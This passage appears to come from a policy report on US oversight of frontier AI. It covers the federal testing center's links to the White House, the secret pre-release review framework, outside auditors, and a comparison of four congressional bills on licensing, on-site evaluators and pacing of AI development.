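The center has good reasons to keep some findings private. Developers share unreleased models in confidence, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. But the two reports from 2024 show that the center can publish useful results on American models with the developers' cooperation. It could publish a summary a few weeks after each launch and leave out the methods of attack.

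### The center's ties to the White House

The White House became involved in running the center months before the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center in about April 2026, according to a Commerce official cited in the report that Reuters summarized on October 12. Under the plan, the three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

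In November, two former government officials described a looser, informal reporting arrangement to the Associated Press. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political officials could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped these posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Events earlier in the year give the critics some support. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, its web page on the newest testing agreements. Cairncross,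 one of the two officials who would supervise the testers, had also helped order the pause in their reports.

Supporters of the move reply that a center closer to the President would have more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, since a White House official can get several departments to respond to an alarming result much faster than a laboratory director in Maryland can. Transformer itself argues that the American system for vetting models has little effect on outcomes, and contrasts it with Britain's institute, which is its government's main office for this work.

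The center has never been legally independent. The President can dismiss both the Secretary of Commerce and the director of NIST, and Congress has not passed the bill that would establish the center in statute. Congress would still have some oversight of the center after the move, since Kratsios and Cairncross both hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and Kratsios testified about the center in July.

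The lack of written rules is more worrying than the location. If nobody has written down who may edit a finding or stop its publication, an auditor may never be able to establish who did. A written rule would keep most of the benefits of the move and remove much of the danger. Under such a rule, the testers would sign their own findings, and their superiors could attach a dissent but not rewrite the text. Anyone who blocked publication would have to record the reason and send it to the relevant committees of Congress.

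### Who saw the framework

Another problem is that some of the companies covered by the August 2026 framework for reviewing models before release have read it and their competitors haven't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. The White House then previewed the final version with selected companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out.

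In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Large companies had a chance to influence the terms and can plan launches around them, while startups have to guess what the terms are.

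In a letter of August 3, 2026, five Democratic U.S. senators asked the administration for its public standards and the names of the officials who make the decisions. They cited the June export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days of private negotiations with the company. The senators warned that customers who can't predict such interruptions may switch to Chinese models.

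The letter contained nine sets of questions, with answers requested within 30 days. One question especially useful to an auditor is how the government records model changes that officials request informally, including when a developer could face export controls if it refuses. A request made by telephone may leave no document for a court, a journalist or Congress to find.

The administration has said little in response. Its main public answer is an official's remark in August that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that isn't secret. In a letter to Protect Democracy obtained by The Information, the Office of the National Cyber Director later explained why it refused to produce key documents.

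The companies with the most models to submit, and so the most to gain from getting around the terms, have already seen them. This weakens a better defense of keeping the terms from the public, which is that publication could help developers evade them.

### Separating the author of the benchmark from its user

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the NSA director both sets the cyber threshold and applies it. If so, the people best placed to notice a flaw in the benchmark approved it themselves, and they have little reason to look for one because finding it would cast doubt on their past decisions.

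As a remedy, the federation proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors. Besides MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it suggests Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. It compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which an assessor examines a product's security and federal officials then decide whether to authorize it.

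Applied to the cyber benchmark, the division of labor could work like this:

1. The NSA, Treasury and CISA write the tasks and propose a threshold.
2. A research center tries the tasks with human experts and several existing models. It looks for broken tasks, leaked answers and scores that change from one run to the next.
3. The agencies correct the benchmark and fix the threshold.
4. Government testers run it on each new model, and the NSA director decides whether the model is covered.
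5. Once or twice a year, the research center repeats a sample of the tests and reports any differences.

Suppose the center repeated the tests on ten models and three scored on the other side of the threshold from before. The agencies would know that scores near the threshold were too unstable for a yes-or-no decision. They could then run more tests on close cases, or treat any model within a few points of the threshold as covered.

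The centers' government contracts restrict their outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers but not of the Defense Department, the NSA's parent. The computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses is a particularly poor choice because the NSA sponsors it. An Energy Department laboratory would be more independent of both. Any assessor's contract should let it send its findings directly to the congressional intelligence committees, and should prevent the NSA from ending the contract early because it disliked a result.

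### Inspectors general and the GAO

Each large department has an inspector general, who audits it from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can demand internal documents, so they are well suited to checking access logs or finding out who stopped a report. Their position has been less secure since January 2025, when Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

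GAO works for Congress, so the President can't direct its audits. It can compare several agencies at once, which suits a job divided among Commerce, Treasury, the NSA and CISA. It can also review classified programs, but intelligence agencies have often resisted giving it access, so the NSA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees are probably better placed to examine the benchmark.

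Neither GAO nor any inspector general is known to have published an audit of the testing center's evaluations or of the reviews under the 2026 order. GAO's audits of related duties show what such an audit might find. In September 2024, GAO reported that agencies had carried out all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it examined from the 2023 order. Three months later, it criticized the infrastructure risk assessments. The agencies had met their deadlines in both cases, but only the second audit looked closely at the quality of the resulting documents.

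A more recent audit found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible military use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office oversees the military's own AI and doesn't monitor developers, but its shortage is a reason to worry about the Steering Committee, which has no authorized positions.

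Lawmakers have asked GAO for two more reviews. In February 2026, House Republicans Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte requested a survey of state and federal AI laws to inform future legislation (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations*, 2026). In August, a group of House Democrats asked whether CISA can still do its job after losing nearly a third of its staff (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026). Nearly 1,000 people had left, and CISA's acting director had planned to hire 300. CISA's capacity matters for frontier AI because it is one of the three agencies in charge of the cyber benchmark.

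A first audit of the 2026 reviews could begin with dates, without revealing any test questions. For each model, the auditor would record when the developer offered it, when testers got access, when they finished, who received the results and when the model launched. If testers often finished after the launch, or if nobody outside the testing team had received the results, Congress would know where to intervene. The auditor could then check whether officials had treated the developers of models with similar scores alike, and ask for the written reason for any difference.

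## Judging a proposed law against the steps

The three serious frontier AI proposals before Congress are all recent. The House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) released its draft text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They had taken it from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking.

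The table compares each proposal, and an older Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, on the same eight questions. "July" marks a feature of the original FRONTIER Act that the revision may have changed. "Open" marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison, or AGORA's summary of the older bill, doesn't settle.

| Question | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) | Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) |
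| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | New statute | New statute | New statute | New statute |
| Agency | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for the department's testing center | Energy Department |
| Trigger | July: compute, revenue and spending | Advanced models; exact line open | Frontier models; exact line open | Compute threshold |
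| Company reports | July: registration, published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Open | Safety frameworks and incident reports; most duties start after 18 months | Information about the system before release |
| Testing | Outside verifiers; July: yearly audits | Outside verifiers, with government approval before release | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or public use | Standardized and classified tests in a government program |
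| Staff and money | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Reports to Congress | July: yearly GAO report on the verifiers | Open | Open | Plan for permanent oversight within 360 days |
| Checks on the agency | Open; July: conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers | Open | Sponsors promise due process; details open | Open |

All four would settle the question of authority, because a statute wouldn't depend on section 705 of the Defense Production Act and a new president couldn't revoke it.

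The largest gap is in funding. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for Commerce's testing center, ten times its present budget. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

### One model under three bills

The bills differ most in when an official learns about a dangerous result. In the earlier example, the fictional company Northgate found on September 20 that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, and released the model with added safeguards on October 8.

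Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working at Northgate would probably have seen the result within days. Under MONITOR, Northgate couldn't have launched without approval, so officials could have asked about biology first. Under FRONTIER, Northgate could have launched on schedule if it had followed its own published safety framework. If the revised bill keeps the July version's yearly audits, an outside verifier might not have examined the decision until months later.

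### Approval before release

Today a developer can launch a model before a voluntary review is finished. MONITOR would make it wait, but the developer could challenge a formal refusal in court. That is hard to do when an official only phones to suggest a delay.

Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill is aimed at "the most advanced" and most dangerous AI development. Outside organizations would verify the models, so the regulator's staff would mainly read reports and make decisions, and the office could be small. If five developers each submitted a model every six weeks, the office would receive about 43 applications a year. If each application took three people two weeks, the work would total 258 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff. If three developers released models at Google's autumn 2026 pace, the office would need about twelve.

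These figures hold only if the staff can trust the verifiers' reports. If the staff have to repeat the tests, they need the much larger team that a government testing program requires.

A licensing law also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. Two companies planning a large merger can usually go ahead after 30 days unless the antitrust agencies intervene. A short-staffed AI office would delay launches under the drug rule and let models through unreviewed under the merger rule. The drug rule is safer, but only if Congress pays for enough reviewers or lets the regulator charge fees, as it does for drugs.

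Developers also change their models constantly, so MONITOR would be unworkable if every change needed a new approval. The July version of FRONTIER addressed this sensibly by having the regulator define a "substantial" modification by rule.

A harder problem is that approval before release doesn't cover models used only inside the company. The unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't have needed a license at that point. Schiff may have intended something broader. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. If MONITOR's verifiers worked inside the companies all year, they could cover internal use too.

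### Evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current bills that has the government do the testing itself, and it covers internal use as well as release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and it moves them after some years so that they don't become too friendly with the operator. AI evaluators would need the same rotation, and probably a temporary ban on taking jobs with the companies they evaluated.

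Eight evaluators at each of five companies would be 40 people. They would cost $12 million a year at $300,000 each, or nearly $26 million at $642,000 each, the cost per full-time year implied by NIST's request for new staff and equipment. Either figure is more than the testing center's whole budget, which also has to cover assessing Chinese models and writing standards.

The draft would also let the center impose requirements on developers, who have shared models with it partly because it couldn't punish them. Losing some of that cooperation may be justified, because on-site evaluators depend less on a company's goodwill. But the bill has to specify what evaluators can see, since one with access only to the office would learn much less than one who could also read the records of every internal agent.

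Hashim and colleagues consider the provisions on the pace of development the most important in the bill. The center could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Inputs such as chips are fairly easy to count, but a limit on capabilities needs an agreed measure, and each candidate has problems. For example, a limit of 0.05 a year on the fall in pretraining loss would have allowed OpenAI's pace until February 2026, which was 0.022, but not its pace afterward, which was 0.156. However, a company that chose its own test text, as OpenAI did, could choose text on which its models improved slowly.

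### The 18-month start

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would be about 11 times bigger by then. If the bill became law after July 20, 2027, its main duties would start under the next president, whose appointees might not want to carry them out.

The delay is defensible because the center would have to write safety standards, take public comments on them and hire people who can apply them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took more than ten months just to propose its much simpler reporting rule. The July version of FRONTIER allowed 180 days for each of three sets of rules, which looks optimistic.

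The sequence is harder to defend. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders halting a dangerous model, but the evaluators and reports that could show which models are dangerous would come later. For more than a year, the Secretary would have to rely on voluntary testing, press reports and tips like the one that apparently led to the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

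Drafters could fix this without rushing the standards. A statute could require basic facts and incident reports after 90 days, since BIS sent out its 2024 survey in under three months. It could then place the first evaluators in the leading companies after six months and leave the binding standards until month 18.

### No binding federal standards in FRONTIER

A *safety standard* in this sense is a limit the government sets on what a model may do or how a company must control it. FRONTIER has none that bind developers. Under the July version, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a large developer would instead write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and license the organizations that check them.

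Setting minimum requirements for a company's framework is weaker than setting a standard for its models. Officials might require every framework to name a limit on help with biological weapons, but each company would choose the limit. A careless company with a permissive framework could then pass its audit while a careful one failed for missing a stricter target it had set itself, so developers would learn to promise less.

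The approach does have advantages. Nobody yet knows how to write a good numerical standard for many of these dangers, and a bad one could last for years. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and officials could later turn the best practices into rules if Congress gave them the power.

Several smaller choices in the July version deserve another look if they survive in the revision:

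- The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. As training methods improve, small developers with dangerous models would stay outside the law.
- The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary. The Senate would therefore not question the person who regulates the industry.
- The bill text, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), set the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 (more than 50 people or $1 billion). An incident duty tied to that definition would miss a case like the Medicare breach.
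- Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. That is about 7% of the cost of renting chips for one training run at 10^26 operations. The criminal penalties that the summary also mentions would probably worry executives more.

The revision removed one of the bill's most disputed features. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her calling the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

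### Private verifiers or government testers

FRONTIER and MONITOR both depend on independent verification organizations, and there may not be enough good ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* supports independent assurance but notes that a private market for it does not yet exist. A few firms test models, but mostly for the developers. Congress would be creating demand for verification and hoping that qualified organizations appear that don't already work for the companies they would check.

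The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same issue about a plan from OpenAI. It argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors starting from scratch. This is a good argument at the industry's current size, but if 50 companies trained frontier models, a federal team would struggle and licensed private firms would look better. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also looked to federal testing in the principles she released in October.

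### The 2025 bill and the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put a different department in charge, giving the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers above a compute threshold would have to take part before putting a model on the market. The penalty for releasing a model without complying would be at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Ten days of penalties would total at least as much as the July FRONTIER bill's maximum.

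The Department of Energy has the weapons experts and the supercomputers. It would be a weaker choice for testing hacking skills, and it would have to build the working relationships with developers that Commerce already has. The public would also be able to read little about classified tests.

The bill is strongest on reporting to Congress. According to the text on congress.wiki, the Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on data from the program. The program would also have to develop options, up to and including nationalization, for controlling *artificial superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people). MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a source of the "situational awareness" the government needs. One report is not enough for that, but requiring a yearly report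 would improve any of the newer bills.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

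The SAFE AI Act is the closest match, because it also puts evaluators inside companies and lets officials limit the pace of development. Amodei's waiting period would be easier to audit than a limit on capability growth because the auditor would mostly need two dates, though someone would still have to define "much stronger".

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, for instance through rules that large companies can afford to follow but their smaller rivals can't.

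Anthropic's recent history gives the charge some support. In October the company circulated a draft bill that, its spokesperson told Agence France-Presse, would require developers to test the most powerful models, be open about the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked text much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

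The charge fits the November outline less well, because a power to block training would hurt the leading companies most. A high threshold also limits the harm to small rivals, since a startup that can't afford an audit is unlikely to spend $140 million on a training run. Congress should worry more about the details that lobbyists can influence after a bill passes, such as who may become a licensed verifier and which model changes need a new review.

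Cost is otherwise a weak objection for companies of this size, though a serious one for the agencies. Delay is the best argument against MONITOR, since a month's wait can matter a lot to a developer whose competitors release new models every few weeks. Evaluators with full access to a company could leak its trade secrets, and a regulator that publishes nothing could hide its own mistakes, so a bill needs penalties for leaks and a duty to publish a summary of each decision. The July version of FRONTIER did best on openness, with published frameworks and a public registry.

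### If each bill passed unchanged and unfunded

FRONTIER would fail at the testing step. With no staff to license verifiers, the regulator would have no approved organizations to do the audits. Companies would probably still publish frameworks and send in incident reports, but few officials would have time to read them.

MONITOR would fail at the decision step. Two borrowed employees could handle about 15 of the 43 applications in the earlier example, leaving 28 waiting at the end of the first year. Companies and the White House would press for quick approvals, so the license would probably certify very little.

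The SAFE AI Act would fail at the staffing step. At the higher cost per evaluator, the center's $10 million would pay for about three evaluators at each of five companies and no staff for its other work. The Secretary could still halt a model, but would have poor evidence for the decision. The section holding developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties would work best, because victims would bring the cases and courts would apply the law. A victim who didn't know about the break-in couldn't sue, so the section depends on the incident reports.

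Testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could start soonest because it could use the Department of Energy's existing computers and experts. But those experts are in short supply and have other jobs, so a ban on releasing untested models would leave developers waiting for them.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

None of the four bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, which makes a strong law much more likely, but the sponsors will have to introduce new bills and will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
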